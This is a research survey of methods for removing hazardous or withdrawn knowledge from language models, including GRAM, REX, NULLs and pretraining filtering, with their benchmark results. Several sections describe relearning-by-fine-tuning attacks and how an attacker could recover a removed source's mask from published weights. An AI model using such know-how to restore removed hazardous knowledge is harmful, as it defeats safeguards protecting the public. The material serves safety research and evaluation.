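A generally weaker model might also take longer to relearn. The test was therefore repeated with filtered models stopped early in training, at the point where they matched SGTM on general knowledge. SGTM then took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered model. It improved faster on biology at the start, which suggests that deletion had disturbed some of the knowledge without removing it.

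SGTM in this form is a poor way to offer two versions of a model. Even before deletion, when the model was meant to retain its biology knowledge, an ordinary model could have matched it on biology with 85% less computation, because the small reserved part had to learn the subject almost alone. Reserving more neurons and letting biology text change more of the shared weights cut that figure to 30%, but also made deletion less effective, lowering the same figure after deletion from 99% to 88%.

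### How GRAM works

The method of Roland and colleagues, published in July 2026, is designed for switching abilities on and off. Its name is GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer keeps a full-sized feedforward network, the core, and gains one small network for each field. If $E_1$ is the core and $E_2,\dots,E_N$ are the modules, the layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

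where each $m_i$ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. Unlike a mixture of experts, GRAM has no router. During training the data's label decides which modules are on, and afterwards the developer decides.

| Text in the batch | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that change |
|---|---|---|
| One of the special fields | Core and that field's module | The module always; the core and other shared weights with probability $p_{\text{as}}$ |
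| Core text | Core, plus one random module with probability $p_{\text{cr}}$ | Every part that is on |
| Unlabelled text | Core and all modules | All of them |

The second setting, $p_{\text{cr}}$, trains the core to work both with and without modules. In a test on children's stories with $p_{\text{cr}}=0$, the model did much better on core text with its modules off than with one on, because no module had trained on such text. At $p_{\text{cr}}=1$, the core relied on a module and did badly without one. At values in between, the model performed similarly with and without a module.

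To compare fields and model sizes, Roland and colleagues use a compute ratio. They train an ordinary baseline model on all the data and fit a curve $L_i$ that gives its loss on field $i$ after each training step. For a model $M$ with final loss $\ell_i(M)$ on that field,

$$\text{CR}_i(M)=\frac{L_i^{-1}(\ell_i(M))}{L_i^{-1}(\ell_i(M_{\text{baseline}}))}.$$

A ratio of 0.5 means the model predicts the field's text as well as the baseline did halfway through training. The ratio for a removed field doesn't fall to zero even with perfect filtering, because general text teaches a model grammar, common words and some of the subject.

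### Five models from one run

The main experiment trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of core text and 160 million tokens of auxiliary text. The auxiliary text was divided equally between virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. The core text was mostly educational web pages and other code, but it also included general scientific papers so that the model could learn the format of a paper without relying on the auxiliary subjects. The settings $p_{\text{as}}=0.5$ and $p_{\text{cr}}=0.2$ both allowed some mixing.

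For comparison, Roland and colleagues trained five filtered models, one on core text alone and four on core text plus one field each. GRAM's performance was close to theirs on core text, on the fields it kept and on the fields it removed. It also resisted relearning about as well as the filtered models when trained on half a million tokens from each removed field. Roland and colleagues call this a limited attack and expect a larger one to bring back part of the knowledge, even in filtered models.

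A smaller test used a model with 26 million parameters and children's stories sorted by topic. MaxEnt is an approximate unlearning method. The adapters were trained on top of a filtered model.

| Method | Core stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
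| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered model reached 0.78 on topics it had never trained on, because children's stories are so similar. DEMix, which trains each expert from scratch on its own kind of text, scored only 0.25 on core stories. GRAM kept a clear gap between topics whose modules were on and topics whose modules were off, with up to 20 topics in separate modules.

GRAM produced its five versions with as much training computation as one ordinary run, while filtering took five runs. The saving depends on how many versions a developer needs. GRAM would save no computation for a company that only wants a public model without any of the four fields, because the company could train one filtered model instead. The saving would grow with each version the company added, such as one for virus researchers and another for security researchers.

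### Adapters do nearly as well

In the same experiment, Roland and colleagues also tested a simpler design. They trained a model on core text only, froze it, and then trained one adapter for each field on a mixture of that field's text and core text. The adapters had as many parameters as GRAM's modules, and the total training computation was the same.

At 800 million parameters, the adapters matched GRAM on core text, on kept and removed fields, and in the relearning test. Roland and colleagues reported in an earlier abstract that their method preserved abilities better than adapters, but in the final paper they claim an advantage in only two situations. The conditions suited adapters because each field had just 40 million tokens and training was short. An adapter might be too small to hold a field with much more text.

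The frozen model never trained on text labelled as virology, so deleting the virology adapter removes that text's influence exactly. GRAM achieves the same test scores but doesn't guarantee exact removal. A developer who has complete labels and needs only one field at a time therefore has good reason to choose adapters.

One of GRAM's advantages is that its modules combine well. With all four on, it was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with all four on. Adding four adapters together made the model worse at every field. Because each module can be switched on or off independently, GRAM gives 16 possible versions of the model, which would otherwise take 16 filtered training runs. Roland and colleagues don't yet know why modules combine better than adapters. In a separate test, they used adapters inside GRAM and small networks on the frozen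 model, and found that this swap affected how well each method kept and removed fields less than the training method did, and only slightly.

### Missing labels

GRAM also had an advantage when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues tested this with a 400-million-parameter model, hiding the labels of half the training data. Filtering and adapters treated the unlabelled text as core text, while GRAM turned on every module and let the whole model learn from it.

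| Method | Core text | Removed fields |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Adapters | not given | 0.85 |

Cloud and colleagues found the same pattern with forest stories. The pattern also supports Nardo's argument that removable modules handle labelling errors better than filtering, though the test was easier than the real problem in three ways.

The researchers hid the labels at random, so the labelled half was a representative sample of the field. But a real classifier makes systematic mistakes. It may catch most virology papers but miss forum posts, or text in languages it wasn't trained on. The module may not absorb the missed text if it differs from the labelled text. Roland and colleagues list such errors among the open questions.

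Second, GRAM's training setup distinguished unlabelled text from text labelled as core. A virology paper wrongly labelled as core text would follow the rule for core text and mostly train the core with the virology module off, so absorption couldn't help much. In the SGTM experiment with Spanish, likewise, the missed Spanish text went into the unlabelled group, and the text labelled as English was English. A developer using either method should treat doubtful text as unlabelled and reserve the core label for text that is almost certainly harmless.

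Third, filtering could have done better. A developer with half the data labelled could train a classifier on that half and use it to label the rest. The classifier would miss some text, but probably much less than half of it. Comparing GRAM with such a filter would show how much absorption adds.

### Larger models

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with auxiliary text fixed at 1% of the core text. At every size, GRAM with only the virology module on gave similar results to a filtered model and to adapters. As the models grew, the compute ratio for removed fields fell, and the relearning test recovered less of the removed knowledge. The two largest sizes had only one run each.

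The falling ratio is relative to a baseline of the same size, which also improves with size. Roland and colleagues point out in their summary that larger models are still better at the removed fields in absolute terms. A safety limit on what a public model can do would have to use absolute scores, so a small model could meet the limit while a large one exceeded it, even if the large model had the better ratio.

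At 5 billion parameters, GRAM departed from the trend and was unexpectedly good at virology, the field it was supposed to keep. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in their software, which, like most training programs, adds up gradients from several small batches before each update. In the smaller runs, gradients from core text got mixed into the modules' updates and diluted what the modules learned, so the researchers compensated by showing the model the auxiliary text three or four times as often. For the largest model, they fixed the mixing but kept the extra repetition.

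A check at 200 million parameters supports this explanation. Without the extra repetition, the fix raised GRAM's ratio on kept fields from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the removed fields almost unchanged, at 0.70 and 0.69. The anomaly is therefore weak evidence about removal, but the 5-billion-parameter model did follow a different training recipe from the others.

### Why deleting a module is not exact

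A toy model with two weights shows how hazardous data can influence the core. The model's prediction is the sum of a shared weight and a module weight, both starting at 0. At each step, every trainable weight moves by half the error. Record A, which is hazardous, has a target of 8, and record B, which is ordinary, has a target of 2. The developer trains on A and then B, then deletes the module and keeps the shared weight.

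| Training | Shared weight after deletion |
|---|---|
| Without A | 1 |
| A changes only the module; B trains with the module off | 1 |
| A changes only the module; B trains with the module on | −1 |
| A changes both weights; B trains with the module off | 3 |

In the last row, $p_{\text{as}}$ is above 0, so A changes the shared weight directly. The third row shows the effect of $p_{\text{cr}}$. A doesn't change the shared weight, but it raises the module to 4. When the model then trains on B, it predicts 4 instead of 0, and the shared weight moves down instead of up because the core learns to correct for something the module learned from A.

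With both settings at 0 and complete labels, the core would depend only on core text, and deletion would be exact. Roland and colleagues chose higher values because the model works better with them. In the story experiment, raising $p_{\text{as}}$ from 0 to 1 improved the ratio on core stories from 0.90 to 0.97 and on kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04. It also raised the ratio on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89 before relearning and from 0.78 to 0.97 after it. At 1, every auxiliary batch changed the core, and relearning brought back nearly everything that deleting a module had removed.

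GRAM's core may still be influenced by the removed data, even though GRAM matched filtering closely in the story test, with ratios of 0.77 and 0.78 on removed topics. GRAM was also slightly worse on core stories, and a generally weaker model would do worse on removed topics too, so some influence from those topics could have made up the difference. The lower ratio of 0.69 at $p_{\text{as}}=0$ suggests that this happened.

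In GRAM's 800-million-parameter experiment, the general weights were frozen only about half the time when the model learned from hazardous text, although Anthropic's short public account, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, describes them as always frozen in that case. Deleting the module therefore can't meet a publisher's demand for exact removal, though a small remaining influence may be acceptable for a hazardous subject.

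### Moving knowledge in a finished model

All these methods require training from the start. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, proposed a way to add removable parts to a mixture of experts that has already finished pretraining. Their method, REX, works in four steps:

1. **Copy.** Count how often the router picks each expert for hazardous text and for general text. In every layer, copy the eight experts with the largest difference, and weaken the originals by scaling down their weights.
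2. **Relocate.** Continue training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the new experts. General text changes only the original ones, with the new ones unavailable. Both kinds train the routers, while attention and the other shared layers stay frozen.
3. **Clean up.** Take out the new experts and apply RMU, the approximate unlearning method, to what remains.
4. **Fine-tune and deliver.** Put the new experts back, fine-tune the whole model as usual, and take them out again for the public version.

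Two extra losses in the second step train the router. If $\bar z$ is the average share of the experts' output that comes from the new experts, the first loss is proportional to

$$\max(0,\tau_h-\bar z)\ \text{on hazardous text},\qquad \max(0,\bar z-\tau_s)\ \text{on general text}.$$

The new experts must therefore supply at least a share $\tau_h$ of the output for hazardous text and at most $\tau_s$ for general text. The router can still select a new expert whose share is small, so a second loss pushes the new experts' scores on general text below the selection cutoff by a set margin.

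Jin and colleagues tested REX on three open models using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons. Random guessing would score 25%. This table shows the biology scores for Alibaba's 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 before and after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions.

| Version | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
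| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| New experts removed, no cleanup | 62.9% | not given |
| Cleanup alone, no new experts | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| Both, fine-tuned without the new experts | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| Both, fine-tuned with the new experts back in place (REX) | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| RMU, the best baseline before fine-tuning | 44.1% | 78.3% |

Two other baselines, NPO and SimNPO, ended slightly lower than RMU, at 76.0% and 77.5%, but both had started at 76.4%, so they had removed little. On the other two models, REX rose from 29.6% to 55.0% and from 33.6% to 41.3%. On all three models, its cybersecurity scores stayed between 27% and 34% after fine-tuning.

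Putting the new experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, so those experts contain the knowledge. But much of it also remained in the rest of the model, which means "relocation" partly copied the knowledge instead of moving it. Removing the experts without the RMU cleanup left a score of 62.9%. More than half of the total reduction came from RMU, which suppresses knowledge in weights that stay in the model.

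When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the cleaned model without its new experts, the score returned to almost exactly where it had been before the cleanup (63.0% in the table). The same happened with Intern-S2, the second model. Fine-tuning undid the suppression even though they had removed the life-science examples from the instructions. With the new experts in place, the router could send related text to them, and they absorbed most of the knowledge that came back.

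Only the developer can fine-tune this way, because someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the new experts. Any knowledge that returns when they fine-tune the model further will stay in it. For published weights, the 63.0% is probably a better guide than the 42.8% to what ordinary fine-tuning could eventually bring back, and deliberate training on virology might bring back more. REX is more convincing for a company that keeps its weights private and wants to serve two versions of a model it already has.

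### Post-training a modular model

Nobody has shown how to turn a GRAM model into a chatbot. Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether instruction tuning and reinforcement learning would strengthen the separation or weaken it. The developer has to choose which modules are on during post-training. The core may learn hazardous material from the example answers if all the modules are on, but if they are all off, they may no longer suit the core when the developer turns them on for approved users. Post-training every version separately avoids both problems but gives up part of the savings. The developer could also apply GRAM's rules to post-training, but this requires labels for the example questions and a way to route updates in reinforcement learning.

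REX is the closest available test. The separation weakened after fine-tuning but largely survived. Removing the new experts lowered Qwen3.5's biology score by 48.4 percentage points before fine-tuning and by 38.9 points afterward.

*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) gives some indirect support. It tracked which parts of Mistral-7B, a model without removable modules, mattered for various tasks during fine-tuning. The feedforward parts that supported knowledge tasks mostly stayed in place, while the attention parts that supported skills tended to move. GRAM puts its modules in the feedforward layers, which is encouraging for factual knowledge about viruses, but a skill such as planning a cyberattack may be harder to keep in place.

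Anthropic worked on GRAM with the research company AE Studio. The method has not been used in any of Anthropic's production models, and the company says "we're not sure it ever will be". Roland and colleagues note that it takes engineering effort and adds complexity, which developers of the largest models may prefer to avoid.

### Entangled abilities

Better training rules can't separate abilities that depend on the same knowledge. Someone who understands how vaccines work already knows much of what is needed to make a virus more dangerous. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may necessarily harm another, and claim only that routing could improve the tradeoff.

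Removing biology knowledge with SGTM also removed a good deal of medicine and chemistry. On the general knowledge test MMLU, REX lowered Qwen3.5's score from 82.4% to 77.2% before fine-tuning. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the MMLU questions but 57% to 75% of the drop. Losing this knowledge could be a serious problem for a general assistant that answers health questions.

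It's also unclear how well the measurements capture danger. GRAM and SGTM were judged by how well models trained with them predict text. When Roland and colleagues deleted GRAM's virology module, the loss in a sample sentence rose mainly on specialised words such as "latency" and "viral". A model that is worse at predicting such words probably knows less virology, but it might still be able to help someone carry out an experiment. WMDP comes closer to measuring danger, though it tests whether a model recognises correct answers, not whether it can give practical help.

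Finally, users can supply the missing knowledge themselves. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable to this as filtering. A reply to a post by Roland and colleagues argues that removal is still worthwhile, because a company running a closed model can monitor what users paste in, and a model needs far more computation if it must first process millions of tokens of virology. With published weights there is no such monitoring, so the extra computation is the only remaining obstacle.

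## Giving every source its own removable neurons

GRAM's separate modules suit a few broad subjects, but giving each of several million articles its own module would make the model far too large. Ghosal and colleagues avoid this in their 2026 design, NULLs (natively unlearnable large language models), where sources share a pool of neurons and the model switches on a different combination for each source. The developer removes a source by no longer using its combination.

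### From mislabelled images to repeated stories

The idea began with image classifiers. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, which a network can reproduce only by memorizing them. Each image switched on a few neurons of its own along with a large shared group. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in 10 categories, the network reproduced 99.3% of the wrong labels. Switching off the individual neurons cut this to 3.1% and raised accuracy on new images from 79.3% to 82.7%. It also lowered accuracy on correctly labelled training images from 99.9% to 90.8%, but most of the new errors were on ambiguous or unusual images.

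In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) adapted this to language models. They first tried a stricter separation, in which repeated text changed only the memorization neurons and all other text changed only the general neurons. The model learned slowly because its general neurons learned nothing from the repeated text. Switching off the memorization neurons also made the model worse at ordinary text, because the general neurons had trained with them on and had come to depend on them. The shared weight in the GRAM toy model came to depend on the module in the same way when B trained with the module on.

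Memorization Sinks instead lets every text change the shared neurons, along with some "sink" neurons selected by the text's identifier. In the first test, a 344-million-parameter model was trained on 100 children's stories 128 times each and on 20,000 other stories once. Sinks made up 30% of the neurons in each feedforward layer, and each story used about 30% of the sinks. With all the sinks off, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from near zero to about two thirds of the loss of a model that had not memorized them. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. Some of the memorized text therefore remained in the shared neurons.

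### Why facts from one source settle in its sinks

Reading a source strengthens what the model has memorized from it, while unrelated text wears this away by changing the same neurons. Shared neurons change with every text, but a sink changes only with texts that use it. Suppose $k$ of $N$ training steps are on the source and each adds $a$ to the memory. Each other step that uses the neuron subtracts $b$, and a fraction $p$ of other texts use a given sink. The memory left at the end is then roughly

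$$\text{shared: } ka-(N-k)b, \qquad \text{sink: } ka-p(N-k)b.$$

Ghosal and colleagues prove bounds of this form for a simplified network in which only the last layer learns.

The sinks also reduce how much the shared neurons learn. Suppose a model's prediction is the sum of a shared weight and a sink weight, both starting at 0, and the correct prediction for a fact is 8. Each time the model trains on the source, both weights move by a quarter of the error. Training on unrelated text then halves the shared weight and leaves the sink weight unchanged.

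| Times the source has been read | Sink weight | Shared weight, after the unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 6.3 | 0.5 |

As the sink supplies more of the answer, the error shrinks, and the source no longer pushes the shared weight up enough to offset the unrelated text. But if seven sources state the same fact one after another, each has a new sink that starts at 0, so the shared weight reaches 6.9 and no sink exceeds 2. The story experiment fits this account. The loss on repeated stories, measured with the sinks off, began to rise late in training, as if the shared neurons were losing what they had memorized.

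In the toy model, though, the sink and the shared weight learn equally from the first reading. The sink gains its advantage only through repetition, and pretraining repeats most text little or not at all. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found that other data keeps overwriting passages memorized by Pythia models if they occur more than five times, but on average barely overwrites those that occur five times or fewer. If NULLs behaves the same way, its shared neurons could retain what they learn from a rarely repeated source. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the study used only 32 passages of each kind and simulated the training updates from saved checkpoints.

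Researchers also disagree about where models store memorized text. NULLs has sinks only in the feedforward layers, so whatever the attention layers learn from a source stays in the model after removal. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) supports this placement with evidence that attention identifies the sequence and the feedforward layers store the memory. But Eichin and colleagues could remove memorized text by changing a small set of parameters in both the attention and feedforward layers.

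### The Wikipedia experiment

Memorization Sinks switches off all the sinks after training, but NULLs keeps them in use so that the model can draw on a source until someone asks for its removal. Each source has a mask, a list of ones and zeros that multiplies the outputs of a layer's neurons. The mask keeps all the shared neurons on and selects a few sinks. A pseudo-random number generator computes the mask from the source's identifier and always gives the same result for the same identifier, so the developer doesn't have to store the mask.

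Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia, treating each of about 6 million articles as a source identified by its title. Each feedforward layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, with 100 sinks active per article. Training took seven passes over the data, or about 32 billion tokens in total. When several articles shared a training window, they blocked attention between the articles.

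For the test, the researchers turned sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions and had GPT-5 write plausible wrong answers. Their measure, the truth ratio, is

$$\text{TR}=\frac{P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\tilde a\in A}P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where $q$ is the question, $\hat a$ is the correct answer, $A$ is the set of wrong answers, and $|\hat a|$ is an answer's length in tokens. The exponents prevent long answers from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. If the correct answer scores 0.3 and the wrong ones average 0.1, the ratio is 3. Anything above 1 counts as knowing the fact.

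The researchers simulated removing a target article by using the mask of the most similar other article. They compared the results with those of a model trained without the target article.

| Kind of fact | Definition | After removal in NULLs |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | In one article, and the retrained model gets it wrong | Lost |
| Inferred | In one article, but the retrained model gets it right | Kept |
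| Shared | In several articles | Kept |

The retrained model's answers define the first two groups, so its results on them are expected. NULLs, however, lost and kept the same kinds of facts as the retrained model without labels to distinguish them. Two approximate unlearning methods, gradient ascent and NPO, damaged facts from similar articles about as quickly as facts from the target.

The researchers also varied the number of sinks in experiments on a quarter of Wikipedia. Raising the active sinks per article from 50 to 250, with the same overlap between masks, increased the average truth ratio from about 1 to 5.8 but had no consistent effect on how much knowledge the model retained after removal. A smaller pool of sinks with more overlap between masks weakened recall and let slightly more knowledge leak into the shared neurons.

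### Removing the Harry Potter books

Ghosal and colleagues trained a second 1-billion-parameter model on 3.8 billion tokens of web text and the seven Harry Potter books. They sorted the web text into 5,000 clusters by meaning, gave each cluster a mask, and gave the books one mask together. When they replaced the books' mask with the nearest cluster's, the model matched one trained only on the web text, both in its loss on the books and in its performance on 200 questions about them. Given the opening of the first book, it wrote about Hogwarts with the books' mask on and about a city council with that mask off.

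Two tests then checked whether the books could be recovered. In the first, a program searched for short prompts that would make the model reproduce passages, and scored each passage by dividing its length by the length of the shortest prompt that produced it. NULLs scored about the same as the comparison model, which had never trained on the books. The second test fine-tuned the models on part of the books and measured the loss on another part. NULLs relearned at about the same speed as the comparison model, while fine-tuning reversed NPO on an ordinary model within 10 steps. Both tests kept the books' mask off, so they don't cover an attacker who can turn it back on.

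NULLs also did about as well on general tests as a standard model with the same number of parameters.

| Test | NULLs | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 42.8% | 43.4% |
| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 53.0% | 51.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 63.9% | 63.1% |
| Average | 56.0% | 55.5% |

Random guessing scores 50% on Winogrande, so the benchmark could hardly have detected any harm. Nobody has tested NULLs on larger models, which have more capability to lose.

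### What permanent deletion would do

Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a developer could also set a source's sinks to zero permanently, but they did not test this. A calculation from the Wikipedia settings shows the difficulty. On average, each sink neuron serves

$$6{,}000{,}000\times\frac{100}{8{,}000}=75{,}000$$

articles. Deleting one article's sinks empties 1/80 of the pool, and after $n$ deletions the expected share still working is $(1-1/80)^n$.

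| Articles permanently deleted | Share of the pool emptied |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 55 | 50% |
| 183 | 90% |

Since the masks are random, every remaining article loses about the same share of its sinks. A few deletions might be tolerable. At the rate used earlier for shards, one request per million records, 6 million articles would mean six requests, which would empty about 7% of the pool. But a service with more requests would soon damage the model's recall of the remaining articles.

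The limit of 55 depends on how much of the pool each mask uses, not on the number of articles. The developer would need about 800,000 sinks per layer to allow 5,500 deletions before half the pool is empty. GRAM's modules are few and don't overlap, so deleting one leaves the others intact.

Removing a single article in NULLs therefore mostly means that the software must not apply that article's mask. The weights don't change, and other articles still use the removed article's sinks.

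### Published weights and erasure duties

If the developer keeps the weights private, it can enforce this rule, and the experiments are good evidence that the model will behave as if it had been retrained. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without following the rule. When a public generator produces the masks from article titles, a user can get a removed article's mask by entering its title. The developer could add a secret key to the generator, but users would still need masks for the remaining articles, and giving them the key would reveal every mask. A list of only the permitted masks would hide the removed one, though an attacker might find it by searching for sinks that help predict related text. For published weights, forbidding the use of a mask is therefore closer to suppressing the data than to removing it.

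Turning off a source's mask may also not satisfy a duty to erase, because a developer who can restore someone's data by entering a title has not clearly erased it. Since the data may still be in the sinks, the model could fail the EDPB's anonymity test, and under the Munich court's reasoning any text memorized there would still be a copy. Masks are more useful as an immediate measure. A developer could stop using a publisher's mask on the day its licence ends, then leave the archive out of the next full training run.

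NULLs also removes a source without using the rest of the data, and Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that such removal cannot always match retraining. For example, a simple classifier might store only the smallest positive example, so the positive examples 3, 5 and 9 give the same model as 3, 8 and 9. If someone withdraws the 3, retraining gives 5 in the first case and 8 in the second, but the stored 3 isn't enough to determine which is right. The model would have to store more examples in advance. For simple classifiers of this kind, the information needed grows at least in proportion to the number of examples people may withdraw. The proofs concern methods that must work on every possible dataset, so they don't contradict the Wikipedia results. They suggest that a model built for easy removal may have to retain more information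 about its training data, which makes a leak of its weights more harmful.

### Choosing masks and sources

A user's question doesn't come with a source identifier, so the system has to choose a mask. Ghosal and colleagues propose converting the prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and picking the source whose text is most similar. A question that compares two people would then get the mask for only one of their articles. The Wikipedia tests of the model's knowledge before removal used the correct article's mask, so they don't show how often the system would choose the wrong one. The search also needs an entry computed from each source's text, and the developer should delete that entry along with the source.

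Sources are fixed once training starts, so if a whole newspaper has one mask, the developer can't remove just one article. Giving every article its own mask can fail too. If ten of the newspaper's articles repeat the same exclusive story, the model may store it in the shared neurons, and switching off all ten masks would leave it in place. The same could happen to a person's details if they appear on many pages. Ghosal and colleagues say that removal requests that don't match a predefined source are an open problem.

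Unnoticed copies cause a similar problem. In the children's story tests, Memorization Sinks still worked when 10% of the repeats had a wrong identifier, but it isolated the stories much less effectively when 50% did. Its larger experiments used a hash of each document's tokens as the identifier, so a reprint with one changed word would get a different mask unless the developer grouped the two versions before training.

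As with GRAM, nobody has tested whether the separation survives post-training. An example answer used in post-training may combine facts from many articles. If it repeats a fact from an article whose mask is off, the shared neurons may learn that fact, and switching off the article's mask later would not remove it. Ghosal and colleagues suggest adding a post-training penalty to discourage knowledge from moving out of the sinks.

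## Filtering data before training and unlearning after it

Shards, experts, modules and sinks all require the developer to change how a model trains. The developer can instead keep the same training method and either filter out unwanted data before training, or train on everything and alter the finished model when a problem appears. The model never trains on the items a filter catches, while altering a finished model usually only suppresses what it learned. Most research on these two approaches compares them on hazardous subjects.

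### Three filtering studies

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter. They used a language model to list key terms, such as "pathogen", from about 24,000 documents related to hazardous biology. The first stage passed every training document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining data. A small classifier then screened the rest. The whole filter took less than 1% of the computation used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more of the terms.

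Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a small fine-tuned language model to score every document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those that scored above a threshold. They also tried adding a second check by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that had been the most accurate classifier on AI-written test documents, but this slightly raised the trained model's score on hazardous questions. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones, so a classifier's test accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it filters.

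Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents, so an article about indoor farming could lose a phrase about food poisoning and keep everything else. They tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject, while keeping its knowledge of biology. Replacing the medical tokens with a placeholder worked better than leaving them in the input and excluding them from the loss. For the same reduction in medical knowledge, token filtering harmed biology knowledge less than document filtering did.

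| Study | Largest model | Knowledge of the removed subject | Other abilities | Resistance to fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | No better than guessing when the model scores each answer separately | No loss found | Up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" | 33.7% of questions right before, 30.8% after; guessing gives 25% | No significant loss | Not tested |
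| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion parameters | About the same as guessing on two medical exams | Slightly worse at biology | 13 times as many tokens as an unlearned model |

Anthropic's drop looks small partly because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 percentage points above chance, and the filter removed a third of that margin. A model can also do well on the multiple-choice questions without the knowledge they test. On the biology part of WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge used for REX, O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore used only questions that other models could not answer from the choices alone, and a format that does not show the choices side by side.

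Rathi and Radford also estimated that, to predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model, an ordinary model would need about 30 times less computation with document filtering and more than 7,000 times less with token removal. The first figure is close to the 20-fold (95%) reduction that Shilov and colleagues found with their weak filter. The second is less certain because it apparently comes from extending the curve well beyond the models they trained. Computation grows with the square of model size in this kind of training, so their smallest model, with 61 million parameters, took only about 900 times less computation than the largest.

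When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made token filtering much less effective. A lower threshold compensates for a poor classifier by removing more text of every kind, and large models can still learn most ordinary subjects from what remains. But Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, and filtering would then stop becoming more effective with scale.

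### How long a filtered model resists fine-tuning

The attack by O'Brien and colleagues in *Deep Ignorance* ran for 10,000 steps and took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models resisted it throughout, whereas earlier safeguards for open models usually failed within a few hundred steps. Filtering looks far weaker in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), where 100,000 tokens of medical papers were enough to bring a filtered model with about 1 billion parameters back to the level of an unfiltered one. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood about 3,000 times as much text.

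The difference probably comes mostly from the test, though the models also differed in size and training length. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about biology, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted the text of medical papers. A model can improve at prediction just by picking up the style and common vocabulary of such papers, but learning the facts takes much more text. A developer who wants to know how long a filter would delay an attacker therefore needs a test close to the harm in question.

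### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

DETER combines filtering with training steps that raise the loss on some of the removed data. Glarou and Jaggi first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step to raise the loss on the most medical quarter of what they had removed. Both kinds of step updated the same weights but used separate optimizer states. When they shared one state in a small model, its loss on biology abstracts rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57.

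This table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER required 20 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering alone, but this was only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the number used in pretraining. DETER barely affected performance on general text and harmed it on biology only slightly more than filtering did. Its advantage over token filtering on medical questions disappeared by the end of a longer attack. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once and used weaker suppression for the largest one, so the trend with size is uncertain.

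Filtering guarantees that a model never trains on the removed documents. DETER gives up this guarantee because it uses some of those documents to push the model's weights away from the subject. The finished model therefore depends on them, and if the writer of one later demands its removal, the developer has to retrain. DETER is suited to removing knowledge of hazardous subjects, but not to handling demands to withdraw data.

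### What filtering cannot do

Filtering can only remove data that the developer decided to exclude before training. If a publisher withdraws its archive a year later, or someone discovers a hazard that was missed, the developer has to retrain the model.

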